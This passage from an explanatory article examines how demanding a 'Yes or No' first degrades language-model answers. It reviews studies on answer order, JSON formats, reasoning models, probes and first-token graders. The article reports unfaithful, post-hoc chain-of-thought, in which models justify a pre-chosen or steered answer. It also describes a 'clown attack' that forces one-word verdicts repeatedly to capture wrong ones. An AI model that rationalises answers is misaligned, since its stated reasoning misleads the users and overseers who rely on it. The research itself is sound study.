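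In another test, Liang and colleagues asked whether a picture supported a statement, contradicted it or left it open. On contradictions, Qwen scored 79.2% when it reasoned first and 52.1% when it answered first, on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. The other model, LLaVA, did better when it answered first, scoring 75.6% compared with 62.4% when it reasoned first. On 1,075 easy questions that combined a picture with general knowledge, Qwen did about equally well reasoning first (86.2%) and answering first (87.8%). Some of the differences may come from formatting, because Qwen's reasoning-first replies more often broke the requested format and couldn't be scored properly.

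### Changing the format

Software often asks a model to reply in JSON, a format of labelled fields that other programs can read. Putting an "answer" field before a "reasoning" field has much the same effect as "Begin with Yes or No". But asking for JSON can also change the prompt and the length of the reply, so a drop in accuracy doesn't show that the order of the fields caused it.

Salinas and Morstatter found that asking for a format, such as JSON or a list, changed at least 10% of the answers, about twice the effect of adding a space to ChatGPT's prompt. Their tasks included true-or-false questions about a passage. Without a format request, the models usually gave the answer within a longer text, so the request could reduce the room for reasoning as well as change the form of the answer. ChatGPT scored 79.6% with no format request, 78.5% when asked for JSON and 73.2% when OpenAI's JSON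 setting enforced the format.

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested field order by accident. One of its tasks was to join the last letters of several words, so that "red green blue" becomes "dne". GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 56.7% in ordinary text and 1.8% in JSON mode. The researchers had meant the model to reason first, but every JSON reply put the answer field before the reasoning field. Because the format changed as well, the whole drop can't be attributed to order.

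On classification tasks, where the model chooses from a fixed list of labels, Tam and colleagues often found that requiring a format did not lower accuracy. In the task closest to a yes-or-no question, models judged whether a sentence about sport was plausible. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 79.9% in ordinary text and 77.8% in JSON mode, while Llama 3 8B improved from 69.5% to 72.1%. On a medical test with 49 possible diagnoses, Gemini's accuracy rose from 41.6% to 84.9%. They suggest that the format helped by restricting the model to valid answers.

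Kurt published a rebuttal of the study, *Say What You Mean*, on the website of .txt, a company that makes software for structured output. The company has a commercial interest in the question, but Castillo's independent review, *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, found the rebuttal compelling. According to Castillo, it showed that the results for Llama 3 8B came mostly from poor prompts, unfair comparisons and misuse of a second model to extract the answers. Castillo still concluded that structured output can sometimes hurt performance. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) later reused the three reasoning tasks with a prompt that explicitly puts the reasoning field before the answer, which removes the accidental change of order.

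Later studies found that accuracy fell even when models reasoned before answering. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) compared ordinary text with four formats on mathematics, science and logic problems, none of them yes-or-no questions. Average accuracy in six open models fell from 61.5% to 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format. Forcing the models to follow the format lowered it only slightly more, to 55.7%.

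They also report that 24.1% of the answers that were right in ordinary text became wrong when the prompt asked for a format. This rate counts only changes from right to wrong, while the four-point loss in accuracy also reflects changes from wrong to right. About 15 in every 100 questions went from right to wrong, and the average accuracies imply that about 11 went the other way. The rate also doesn't subtract the changes that a trivial edit would cause.

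Some of the losses probably occur because the model has less room to reason. Lee and colleagues found that 71% of the formatted replies were shorter than the ordinary ones, with a median difference of 162 tokens across all replies. Answers went from right to wrong least often when the two replies were about equally long, and more than 40% of the time when their lengths differed most, whichever was longer. This correlation may not be causal, since a question that is hard for the model could change both the length and the answer.

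A format can also help by making a model reason first. On logic puzzles, the open model Nemotron 3 Nano often began its free replies with a completed table of answers before working through the clues, even though it hadn't been told to answer first. When it replied in JSON with a reasoning field to complete first, its accuracy rose by about 8 points.

*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) found that the accuracy a model loses by answering in JSON depends on how close the model is to its limits. Fan tested models on 100 hard mathematics problems, using a long JSON template with fields for each part of the solution, ending with the answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89.3% in ordinary text and 88.7% in JSON, while Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5%. Haiku still scored 80.7% when asked for the same parts in ordinary prose, so the longer instructions explain only some of the fall. On easy school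 maths, JSON changed no model's score by more than 4 points.

Haiku's large loss seems to conflict with the findings of Lee and colleagues, in which JSON did not hurt the same model's performance on mathematics. But Fan attributes the loss mainly to replies that hit a length limit before they were finished, so it is weak evidence about the effect of order. GPT-4o-mini's loss of 28 points is harder to explain, because its limit was four times as high and it finished every reply.

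The largest drop in accuracy came when Fan used forced function calling, which makes a model reply only by filling in the inputs of a program. GPT-4o-mini then tended to submit its answer without writing out any reasoning first, and its accuracy fell from 60% to 10%. This is close to the one-word condition, though the answers were numbers.

Fan cites a 2026 study by Yuan and colleagues that found no causal effect of output format in 43 of 48 scenarios. This result and the small effects on easy questions suggest that large losses in accuracy from format occur mostly on problems the model can barely solve.

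### Questions with only two answers

None of these experiments compares a current model's answers under the exact instruction "Begin with Yes or No" with its free replies on a balanced set of questions, so the size of that instruction's effect is unknown. Two studies from 2026 come close. One tests a prompt that favours an early conclusion, and the other uses real yes-or-no questions.

*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. With hidden reasoning off and a short prompt telling it to work through the situation, task, action and result, Claude was right in all 100 trials. Jo then put the same four steps into an interview-coaching program's prompt, which was more than 60 lines long and also told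 the model to "Lead with specifics". Claude was right in 0 of 20 trials with one version of that prompt and 6 of 20 with another.

In a separate trial with a similar prompt, Claude began "Short answer: Walk", then noted that the car had to be there and ended by recommending driving. Jo blames the pressure to give the conclusion first. This explains that reply well, but not all of the failures. In the version where Claude was always wrong, none of the 20 replies mentioned at any point that the car had to be there. The long prompt seems to have suppressed the reasoning, not just moved it after the verdict. It also set most answers at 30 to 60 words and gave Claude the role of a job candidate, so the order of the answer was far from the only thing that changed. One question isn't enough to establish how common the problem is.

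In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) used 80 yes-or-no questions about invented worlds where facts contradict common sense, such as one where smoking prevents lung cancer. The right answer was "Yes" for 47.5% of them. They compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the first token, which is close to the one-word condition. Eight open models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, scored between 35% and 52.5%, no better than guessing.

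A simple statistical tool that read the models' internal vectors recovered the right answer at least 96.9% of the time. The models evidently contained the information, but this doesn't show that they would have used it if they had reasoned in writing. Ding and Zhang also tried more structured forms of reply, and concluded that the models fail when they have to put the answer into words at all, not just when those words are "Yes" and "No".

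The effect of order is also uncertain for model graders, which are language models that score other models' output. A grader can give its score before or after its reasons. If it works like the models in these tests, the order should matter most when the score depends on checking a calculation, but none of these experiments varied the order for a grader. A useful test would have to compare each score with a careful human one, because a grader that scores some replies too low and others too high can still have the right average.

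## Does reasoning before the answer remove the problem?

Many of the experiments described so far used models without hidden reasoning, or with it switched off. The leading models of late 2026 normally reason before they reply, so they can work out the answer before writing "Yes" or "No". This removes much of the problem. But a model sometimes skips its reasoning, and sometimes it seems to have an answer already and writes reasoning that fits it.

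### How a model can obey the instruction and still reason first

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought, which companies often call "thinking", and then a reply. OpenAI hides the tokens in the chain of thought but charges developers for them. They work like any other tokens, so the model can draw on them when it writes the reply. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes the same order for Gemini, which "reasons internally before responding".

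The instruction to begin with Yes or No applies only to the reply. If a reasoning model gets this instruction with the question about 391, it can still try the divisions in its hidden text, find that 17 × 23 = 391, and then open its reply with "No". In the notation used earlier, its verdict comes from $p(y \mid q, r)$, where $r$ is the hidden reasoning.

The explanation is better too, because the model can copy the factors from its hidden text instead of having to justify a guess. But if the hidden text contains a mistake, the explanation will probably repeat it.

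The newest models make it hard to remove this protection. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers that they can't switch off thinking in these models. Both models also reject prefills, so developers can't write "Yes" at the start of a reply. The previous version, Claude Fable 5.1, usually followed the instruction "answer directly without deliberating", but in Anthropic's tests the same instruction did not stop Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort or above. (Effort controls how much a model reasons, and Fable 5.2 defaults to high.) OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra rejects any request that sets its reasoning effort to "none".

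### When the model replies without reasoning

Developers can still switch off reasoning in many other current models, usually to save time or money. *Reasoning*, the UK AI Security Institute's guide to its model-testing software, lists what each company allows. The table combines that list with documentation from Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Model | Can developers switch off reasoning before the reply? |
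|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Yes, though it still writes short notes between uses of tools |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Yes, at high effort or below |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | Yes |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Yes |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | Yes, and it is off by default |

With reasoning off, a model asked to begin with Yes or No must answer before writing out any reasoning, as the chatbots of 2023 did, though it may know more than they did and do more computation in one pass.

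A model may not reason every time, even when developers can't switch reasoning off. Anthropic calls thinking in Fable 5.2 "always on", but the model decides when to think and how much. According to Anthropic's guide *Adaptive thinking*, whose examples use an earlier model, Claude almost always thinks at high effort, may skip thinking for simple questions at medium effort, and skips it at low effort for simple tasks where speed matters most. Claude Opus 5.5 runs at medium effort by default. According to UK AISI, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models may also use no reasoning tokens on prompts they judge to be easy, even at higher effort levels. A company could produce the same effect by sending easy-looking questions to a faster model.

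Many questions that cause flips look easy, so a model may skip the reasoning that would protect it. "Was 1900 a leap year?" is short, and a familiar rule gives the wrong answer. The question about walking or driving to the car wash looks trivial. A model has to judge how hard a question is before working on it, so a shortcut that makes the wrong answer look obvious may also make reasoning look unnecessary.

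Asking the model to respond quickly could also bring the problem back. According to OpenAI's documentation, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 can write visible text before and between stretches of reasoning. For products where users shouldn't have to wait, OpenAI suggests asking for a short preamble before the deeper reasoning. A preamble such as "Let me check" is harmless, but if the prompt also contains "Begin with Yes or No", the model might put its verdict in the preamble, before the deeper reasoning can affect it.

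A strict limit on output length can cause a different failure from a hasty "Yes". Hidden reasoning counts towards the limit, so a model can reach it before writing any visible text, and the user gets an empty reply. OpenAI recommends that developers who are new to reasoning models reserve at least 25,000 tokens for the reasoning and reply together. A low effort setting is more likely than a length limit to cause a wrong first word, because the model still answers but reasons less beforehand.

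### How much does reasoning gain now?

Small open models still gain a lot from writing out their reasoning. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles about the order of several objects. The model solved 58% when answering directly and 85% when reasoning first. On an artificial task with chains of rules, Llama 3.1 8B scored 17.8% without reasoning, the same as guessing, and 51.1% with it.

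Telling a model to reason adds much less than this, because many models now do it anyway. In one blogger's informal test, 40 models each tried ten multiplication problems with and without the words "Think step by step". Of the 400 answers, 31 changed from wrong to right when the words were added and 17 changed from right to wrong, a net gain of 3.5 percentage points. If the words had no effect, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur by chance about 6% of the time. The gain came from numbers of four to seven digits, where it was about 17% to 20%. Accuracy didn't improve for smaller numbers, and numbers of eight digits or more were too hard with any prompt. Nine other additions to the prompt, including flattery, threats and a promised $500, either made no clear difference or lowered accuracy slightly.

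Anthropic found something similar with a newer model. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Publishes Prompting Guidance For Claude Opus 5.5* reports that the company removed an instruction to think carefully from a chat product's prompt. Replies started sooner, with "no clear decline" in quality. Opus 5.5 already adjusts how much it thinks, so the instruction was probably largely unnecessary.

Reasoning models still make mistakes on easy questions, and the mistakes can vary from one attempt to the next. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models from leading companies on 544 text and picture questions that most people can answer, arranged in groups of four close variants. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be consistently right across repeated attempts and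 all the variants in a group. Each of the five could solve every group at least once, so their mistakes came from inconsistency rather than a lack of ability.

Some drop is unavoidable under a stricter standard. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four answers in a row right about 89% of the time. The questions are also harder for models than they look. Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once in four attempts, so the results don't measure how often models fail on everyday questions. The exam also doesn't test what happens when a user dictates the first word. Still, the results show that a single correct reply from a reasoning model, with or without "Begin with Yes or No", is weak evidence that the next one will be correct.

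More reasoning helps with some kinds of mistakes more than others. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning improved visual results far less than results on text and symbols. If a model misreads a picture, it can base all its later reasoning on that mistake.

### Reasoning written to fit an answer

A model can write its reasoning first and still give an answer that doesn't depend on it. Researchers call reasoning "unfaithful" when it doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. They call it "post-hoc" if the model had the answer before it began to reason, even though the answer is written last.

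The first well-known evidence came in 2023, when Turpin and colleagues found that ordinary chatbots could give plausible reasoning that left out the feature of the prompt that had really produced their answer. A reader could not tell from such reasoning that the answer was biased.

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), by Lanham and colleagues, tested whether models' answers depend on their reasoning. They cut off the chain of thought after each sentence and had the model answer from the shortened version. If the answer stopped changing early, they took the later sentences to be post-hoc. The degree of dependence varied with the task and the size of the model. Reasoning improved accuracy on seven of the eight tasks, so at least some of it was useful.

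If the answer stops changing halfway through the reasoning, the second half was unnecessary, but the model may have worked out the answer in the first half. The method suggests that the model had the answer from the start only if the answer is the same with no reasoning at all.

Ignoring the written reasoning isn't always a fault either, because the reasoning can be wrong and most users would rather have the right answer. Lanham and colleagues also inserted mistakes into the reasoning to see whether the answer would follow them. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, point out that a model that can already produce the right answer must then either follow the faulty reasoning to a wrong answer or give the right answer and be unfaithful to its reasoning.

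*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), by Arcuschin and colleagues, comes closest to the clown attack because it uses yes-or-no questions and adds nothing misleading to them. The questions come in pairs that ask for the same comparison in opposite directions:

- Does Lota, Chile have larger area than Buffalo, New York?
- Does Buffalo, New York have larger area than Lota, Chile?

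The right answers are "No" and "Yes". A model that sees the questions separately and says "No" to both has contradicted itself, even if each reply looks reasonable on its own. Arcuschin and colleagues wrote 4,834 such pairs and found that, on some questions, models systematically leaned towards one answer and then justified it in their reasoning.

The pairs don't have the imbalance that weakened the snowballing study, so a model can't raise its score by favouring one answer. Random guessing would also produce contradictions on half of the pairs, but it wouldn't consistently favour the same answer.

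This matters for the clown attack because the models reasoned before they answered. The studies of moral dilemmas and party guests suggested that a lean towards "Yes" or "No" can decide the verdict when a model answers in a single forward pass. Here a lean seems to have persisted even though the models wrote out an argument first, and they seem to have shaped the argument to fit it.

### Predicting the answer before the reasoning starts

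If a model has its answer before it reasons, that answer should already be present in its internal activity. Researchers look for it with a probe, a small statistical tool trained to predict the model's final answer from the vectors inside the network.

Cox and colleagues did this with five small chatbots from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, on four sets of two-choice questions. They took the vectors at the last token before the reasoning began, trained each probe on 500 questions and tested it on another 500. They measured success by the AUC, which is the chance that the probe gives a higher "yes" score to a question the model will answer "yes" than to one it will answer "no". Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The last column shows how much reasoning raised the five models' accuracy on average, calculated from their published scores.

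| Task | AUC across the five models | Average gain from reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Does the sentence contain an anachronism? | 0.988 to 1.000 | +1.2 points |
| Is the behaviour socially acceptable? | 0.993 to 0.998 | −0.2 points |
| Is the sentence about sport plausible? | 0.808 to 0.961 | +9.4 points |
| Does the conclusion follow logically? | 0.688 to 0.878 | +9.7 points |

On the first two tasks, the probes could predict almost every answer before the model wrote any reasoning, and the reasoning barely changed accuracy. On logic problems, the probes did much worse and reasoning helped a lot. Cox and colleagues conclude that the models work out the logic answers as they write, but often have the answers to the other two tasks before they start.

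The sports questions fit this pattern less well, because reasoning helped almost as much as it did on logic even though the answers were fairly predictable. Gemma 2 9B's logic results fit even less well. It gained more from reasoning than any other model, rising from 65.4% to 89.6%, yet its answers were the easiest to predict. If it had settled on its answers beforehand, it should have scored about as well without reasoning. The probe may have detected features of the question that point to the right answer but that the model could use only once it started writing. A successful probe therefore doesn't prove that the model has already made a decision.

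Cox and colleagues also tested whether changing the reasoning changed the answer. They took 50 correct replies for each model and task and replaced the reasoning with three dots. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, at most 20% of the answers changed. But when they inserted reasoning with a mistake that implied the opposite answer, in every model more than half of the answers about anachronisms changed. The probes had predicted these answers almost perfectly, so reasoning can still change an answer that is present before it begins.

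The researchers then tried to cause rationalisations directly. While the model was writing, they added the probe's pattern for "yes" or "no" to the model's internal activity. This flipped answers more often than adding equally strong random patterns did. In one example, the model had correctly judged a sentence about Lionel Messi, but with the pattern added it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and used this to support the opposite verdict. In other cases, the model kept its premises true but drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them. The pattern was still active when the model wrote its final answer, so it may have influenced some answers directly rather than through the reasoning.

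### Do reasoning models also know the answer in advance?

Cox and colleagues also tested one reasoning model. Their probes predicted its answers with some success, but adding the patterns rarely changed those answers.

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. It tried to determine the final answer at each point in the reasoning in three ways. A probe read the model's internal activity, a prompt made the model answer immediately, and a second language model read the reasoning so far and reported whether it had reached a conclusion. If the first two methods find the answer long before the third, the model is writing out deliberation it no longer needs.

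The result depended on how hard the questions were. On a cleaned-up version of MMLU, where many questions mainly require recall, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, while the reader couldn't identify the answer until later. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measure the difference between how fast the probe's accuracy rises and how fast the reader's does, where zero means that they rise together. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA, so GPT-OSS seems to have written more unnecessary reasoning than DeepSeek-R1, even on the hard questions.

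Model size also mattered. The smallest DeepSeek model, with 1.5 billion parameters, started near chance even on MMLU, and its answers became readable mostly in the second half of its reasoning. A bigger model can answer more questions from memory, so it has more chances to write reasoning it doesn't need.

Boppana and colleagues also found that changes of direction and sudden realisations in the reasoning occurred almost only in replies where the probe showed a large shift in the model's leaning. A "wait" is therefore a fairly good sign that the model was really undecided about the question, though not always at that exact moment.

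Other studies differ on how early a decision appears. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) examined whether probes could predict a reasoning model's choice to use an external tool, such as a search function. Across four combinations of two models and two sets of tasks, probes predicted the choice more than 90% of the time before the first token of reasoning, and more than 95% of the time in three of the four. Their accuracy then fell early in the reasoning, which could mean that the reasoning briefly made the choice less settled. High accuracy is less surprising here than on a factual question, because the request often makes it clear whether a tool would help.

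*Why2Speak* (2026) shows why that matters. It examines models that decide whether to act or hold back, and compares its probe with a prediction from the text alone, which had an AUC of 0.631. The probe did hardly better for the first three-quarters of the reasoning, at 0.64 to 0.68, and reached 0.976 only at the end, so there was no sign of an early decision in this case.

A model can contain a sign that it will probably get a question right without containing the answer, just as a student can recognise a type of problem before solving it. *Knowing Before Saying* (2025) predicted from a model's internal activity whether its reasoning would succeed, before it had written any tokens. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found a similar signal within the first few tokens, even after balancing the problems by difficulty. Neither result shows that the model had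 already decided on its answer.

A probe that reads activity in the middle of the reasoning can also seem to find a decision when the model is only about to write a word. Han and colleagues identified this problem using a task in which the model considers several named candidates. Just before the model first mentioned a wrong candidate, a probe trained to predict the next name was right 96.6% of the time, while one trained to predict the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected from guessing. The final answer was unreadable 16 tokens before the model wrote it in its conclusion, but readable 85.7% of the time one token before.

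When Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU with its reasoning on, the result reversed, and the probe could read the final answer much more easily than the next candidate. The model, the task and the probe had all changed, so they couldn't tell which change caused the reversal. The objection is also weaker against the experiments by Cox and colleagues, whose probes read the model's activity before any reasoning began.

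Reasoning can raise accuracy a lot even if much of it only justifies an answer the model has already chosen. Suppose a model has chosen its answer before it starts reasoning on 80 of 100 questions, and is right on 76 of them. On the other 20, it would get 11 right by answering immediately and 18 right by reasoning first. Reasoning then raises its score from 87 to 94. Four of the six remaining mistakes are on questions where the model had already chosen its answer, and for each of these it also writes an argument supporting the wrong answer.

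## What should people who ask, test or build with these models do?

### Is "attack" the right word?

As the name "clown attack" suggests, some people try to make a model fail. Anyone who wants an embarrassing screenshot can choose a hard question, demand a Yes or No first and keep trying until the model gets it wrong. People who see the screenshot can't tell how many attempts came before it. With the right wording, a user may also get a model to endorse a falsehood that it would reject in a longer reply.

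Most people who ask for a yes or no first are in a hurry or are writing software that needs a single word. An attack normally harms someone other than the attacker, but here the person misled is usually the one who wrote the prompt. The trick is also unreliable. Valentin acknowledges in the post *ChatGPT has trouble giving an answer before explaining its reasoning* that the approach "doesn't always work".

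Blaming the user can also excuse a fault in the product. When Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, gave a series of replies flattering Musk, he blamed prompt manipulation, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk Tops Every Grok Matchup, No Matter the Prompt*. Even if he was right, a chatbot that users can push into such replies has a problem that only its developer can fix.

The underlying fault is one of reliability, because the same prompt has the same effect whatever the user intends. Only a few users mean it as an attack. In automated systems, the developer usually writes the instruction to answer with one word, so the failure can happen without an attacker.

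### Forced answers as public evidence

In March 2024, a user asked Google's Gemini whether one should misgender Caitlyn Jenner, a transgender former Olympian, if that were the only way to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Gemini said no, and Elon Musk criticised Google for it. The Daily Dot reported that Grok gave nearly the same answer. OpenAI later considered the question when it revised its Model Spec, its guidelines for how its models should behave. According to The Verge's *OpenAI is rethinking how AI models handle controversial topics*, ChatGPT is now supposed to say that one should misgender someone to prevent mass deaths.

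Christopher Stanley, a security engineer at X, put a similar question to three chatbots and added "Single word yes/no". Gemini and ChatGPT answered no, and Grok answered yes. The Western Journal's *Chilling*, an opinion piece, presented screenshots of the answers as evidence that two chatbots would let humanity die, and as a warning about AI in government. The piece is undated but cites government figures for 2024, so ChatGPT's "no" probably came after OpenAI had published the opposite policy. If so, the one-word answer didn't reflect what OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to say, and it doesn't show what a model would do with real weapons either.

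A forced yes or no can also differ from the fuller answer. Morris (2025), in *Is Elon Musk a good person?*, reported that Grok answered "no" to that question when users demanded a yes or no. Fortune then asked Grok why it believed Musk was a bad person. Grok listed many criticisms and some achievements, and ended by calling the question subjective. The list doesn't show why Grok had said "no", because Fortune had assumed the verdict and asked for reasons to support it.

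Refusing to choose can win praise too. In April 2026, a user demanded yes-or-no answers to a list of questions, and Grok replied, "I reject the forced choice". Lee (2026) reported in *Elon Musk Amplifies Grok AI's Epic Takedown of Midwit* that Musk's post about the exchange had nearly 6.2 million views within hours. Many users admired the refusal, while others thought Grok was avoiding the questions. The refusal was no better evidence of accuracy than a "yes" would have been.

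A controlled experiment shows how much such answers depend on wording. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) repeated a study that had asked models about the trolley problem with the words "Should I pull the lever? Answer only with Yes or No" and had also asked for the number of deaths. These are the shares of "Yes" answers in 100 trials of each version.

| Model | Original prompt | "No or Yes" instead of "Yes or No" | Scenario described in full | "Is it morally permissible?" |
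|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 14% | 100% | 99% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| o3-mini (reasoning model) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| o3 (reasoning model) | 86% | 94% | 94% | 97% |

GPT-4o said "Yes" in 14% of trials and "No" in 17%, and it refused or gave no clear answer in the other 69%, so its low "Yes" rate did not mean that it opposed pulling the lever. Nine days earlier, the same version had said "Yes" in 30% of 1,000 trials of the same prompt. GPT-4o-mini said "Yes" every time, even when Himmelreich reversed the meanings of "Yes" and "No", so its apparent certainty may have had little to do with the dilemma.

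Himmelreich treats the versions as equivalent, but "permissible" is weaker than "should", so a consistent person could answer the two questions differently. The full description is the better comparison because it keeps the original question, and it still moved GPT-4o from 14% to 100%.

An open-ended reply isn't automatically a better guide to a model's views. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) cites research in which models gave substantively different answers to a political test when they had to choose from fixed options. But *GYROval* (2026) reviews similar work and cites studies that disagree about the direction of the effect, as well as one that found fairly consistent answers across formats.

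A wrong one-word answer to a factual question shows that the model can fail under those conditions, but not that it doesn't know the fact. A correct Yes or No is also weak evidence of knowledge, since a guess is right half the time. A screenshot of such an answer would be much more informative if the person who posted it also published the exact prompt, the results of repeated attempts and the model's answer when it could reason first.

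### What a first-token score measures

Developers often use language models as classifiers, for example to decide whether a comment breaks a website's rules, or as graders that choose the better of two replies. Some programs save time by never letting the model write its answer. They run one forward pass and compare the probabilities of the permitted answers as the first token. For a yes-or-no question, the resulting score is

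$$\text{score} = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}.$$

The formula ignores every token except "Yes" and "No". Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 2% and "No" 1%, and spreads the other 97% over openings such as "Let's check". The score is 67% for "Yes", although the model would almost always have started by reasoning. The score therefore measures how far the model leans towards "Yes" before it has written anything. It doesn't measure the chance that the answer is right, or the share of written replies that would conclude "Yes".

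A reply can also begin with a permitted word that isn't meant as the answer. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "A possible answer could be C", which a program that reads only the first word would count as A. On a yes-or-no question, it would likewise count "No doubt about it, 17 is prime" as No.

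Early chat models often wrote a different answer from the one their first token suggested. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared the two on opinion surveys and found mismatch rates from 66.2% for the smallest Llama 2 model to 13.3% for the largest. Refusals caused many of the mismatches, but far from all, and some remained even when the prompt told the model to start with a single letter. On MMLU, the smallest model scored 41.0% on its written answers and 34.9% on its first tokens. The difference was less than one point for the three Mistral models.

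The first token is also easy to influence by accident. When Wang and colleagues included a sample question ending in "Answer: C", the first-token method gave C about 85% of the time for the largest Llama 2 model, while the model's written answers were more evenly spread. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers changed less than first-token answers when the researchers altered the prompt.

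Prefilling part of the reply can reduce the mismatch. Cappelletti and colleagues tested this on MMLU by starting each reply with words such as "my answer is:" and measuring how often the most probable next token was one of the permitted letters.

| Model | Valid first token without prefill | Valid first token with prefill |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.5% | 99.3% |
| Qwen2 7B | 85.9% | 97.0% |
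| Mistral Nemo 12B | 27.6% | 61.9% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.7% | 41.2% |

Average accuracy rose in all eight models tested. The paper describes the improvement as consistent across all models and datasets, but its results include exceptions, such as Gemma 7B, whose accuracy fell from 77.5% to 64.3% on questions about moral stories. A prefill also gives the model no chance to reason before answering.

### When the score misleads

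First-token scores are still in use. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), for example, takes one-token verdicts from five graders. One of its prompts includes an instruction to check the facts "internally" before choosing, but a grader limited to one token has to do all that checking in a single forward pass.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) report the most detailed recent test in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*. They asked five small open models to choose the better of two replies, then swapped their order and asked again. A grader that judges only quality should choose the same reply both times.

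Three Qwen3 models often didn't begin with a verdict, although the prompt asked for exactly one character. In the main set of technical questions, this happened on 12% to 49% of the pairs, depending on the model and the labels. On 924 such pairs, the first-token method reversed its choice 89.7% of the time when the order of the replies was swapped, compared with 47.5% when the models could write before choosing. In nearly all of the first-token reversals, the method had picked whichever reply came first.

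Accuracy, by contrast, usually changed by less than one point, because the models were close to guessing on these pairs under either method, and always picking the first reply is also right about half the time. So a developer who checks only accuracy would miss the problem, and one who measures the grader's preference for the first reply would greatly overestimate it.

How often a model begins with a verdict also depends on the test. Llama 3.1 8B did so on 99.8% of the pairs in Villuri and colleagues' main set, but on 9.5% of the MMLU questions in the other study. Even changing the labels from X and Y to 1 and 2 raised Qwen3-8B's rate from 50.6% to 67.6%. Developers should measure this rate for their own prompt, which takes one forward pass per item and doesn't require an answer key.

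As a compromise, Villuri and colleagues suggest accepting the first token when it is a verdict and letting the model write a full reply only when it isn't. In their tests, this avoided 85.5% of the full replies. But it misses replies that open with one verdict and end with the other, which made up to 5.5% of those they checked. They tested models with at most 8 billion parameters, and only the Qwen3 family produced enough cases to measure the effect, so the percentages may not apply to larger graders.

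### Rewriting a prompt

The simplest remedy is to put the verdict last. Suppose a shop uses this prompt:

> A customer bought headphones on 31 January and returned them on 2 March. We accept returns up to 30 days after purchase. Is the return on time? Begin with Yes or No, then explain.

A reasoning-first version could read:

> A customer bought headphones on 31 January and returned them on 2 March. We accept returns up to 30 days after purchase. Count the days between the two dates and compare the total with the limit. Then finish with one line: "Verdict: on time", "Verdict: late" or "Verdict: it depends on", followed by the missing fact.

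The dates are 30 days apart in an ordinary year and 31 in a leap year, so the right answer is "it depends on the year." The first prompt rules that answer out. The second makes the model count before it decides, and it replaces "Yes" and "No" with labels that state what they mean. Its last line is quick to read and easy for a program to find. Yu and colleagues used a similar layout in their experiments on answer order, where the reasoning-first prompt required a "Reasoning:" section followed by an "Answer:" line.

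The rewritten prompt uses more tokens and makes the reply slower. A length limit may also cut off the reply before the verdict, so a program should treat a missing last line as no answer, not as "late". For a question that only requires recalling a fact, the extra text may help little, as the studies of answer order found.

### Other remedies and their costs

**In JSON and other structured replies, the reasoning field should come before the answer field**, so that the model reasons before it answers. The template should also be short. In tests by Fan, GPT-4o-mini solved 51% of hard maths problems when the reply only had to be valid JSON, and 34% when the prompt included a template of 1,774 characters. Developers can also let the model answer in ordinary text and reformat the answer in a second call, which Lee and colleagues report recovers most of the lost accuracy. The second call may be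 unnecessary with newer models, since Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano lost no accuracy on average when asked for a format. However, GPT-5.4 nano lost 59.4 points on maths when the software strictly enforced XML, another structured format.

**Allowing hidden reasoning** lets the visible reply begin with the verdict without forcing the model to guess, but it can be expensive at scale. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists $20 per million output tokens. If hidden tokens cost the same as visible ones, 500 tokens of reasoning for each of a million comments would cost $10,000, compared with $20 for one-token answers. Reading the comments costs extra in both cases. Developers can lower the effort setting to save money, but this may bring back hasty answers.

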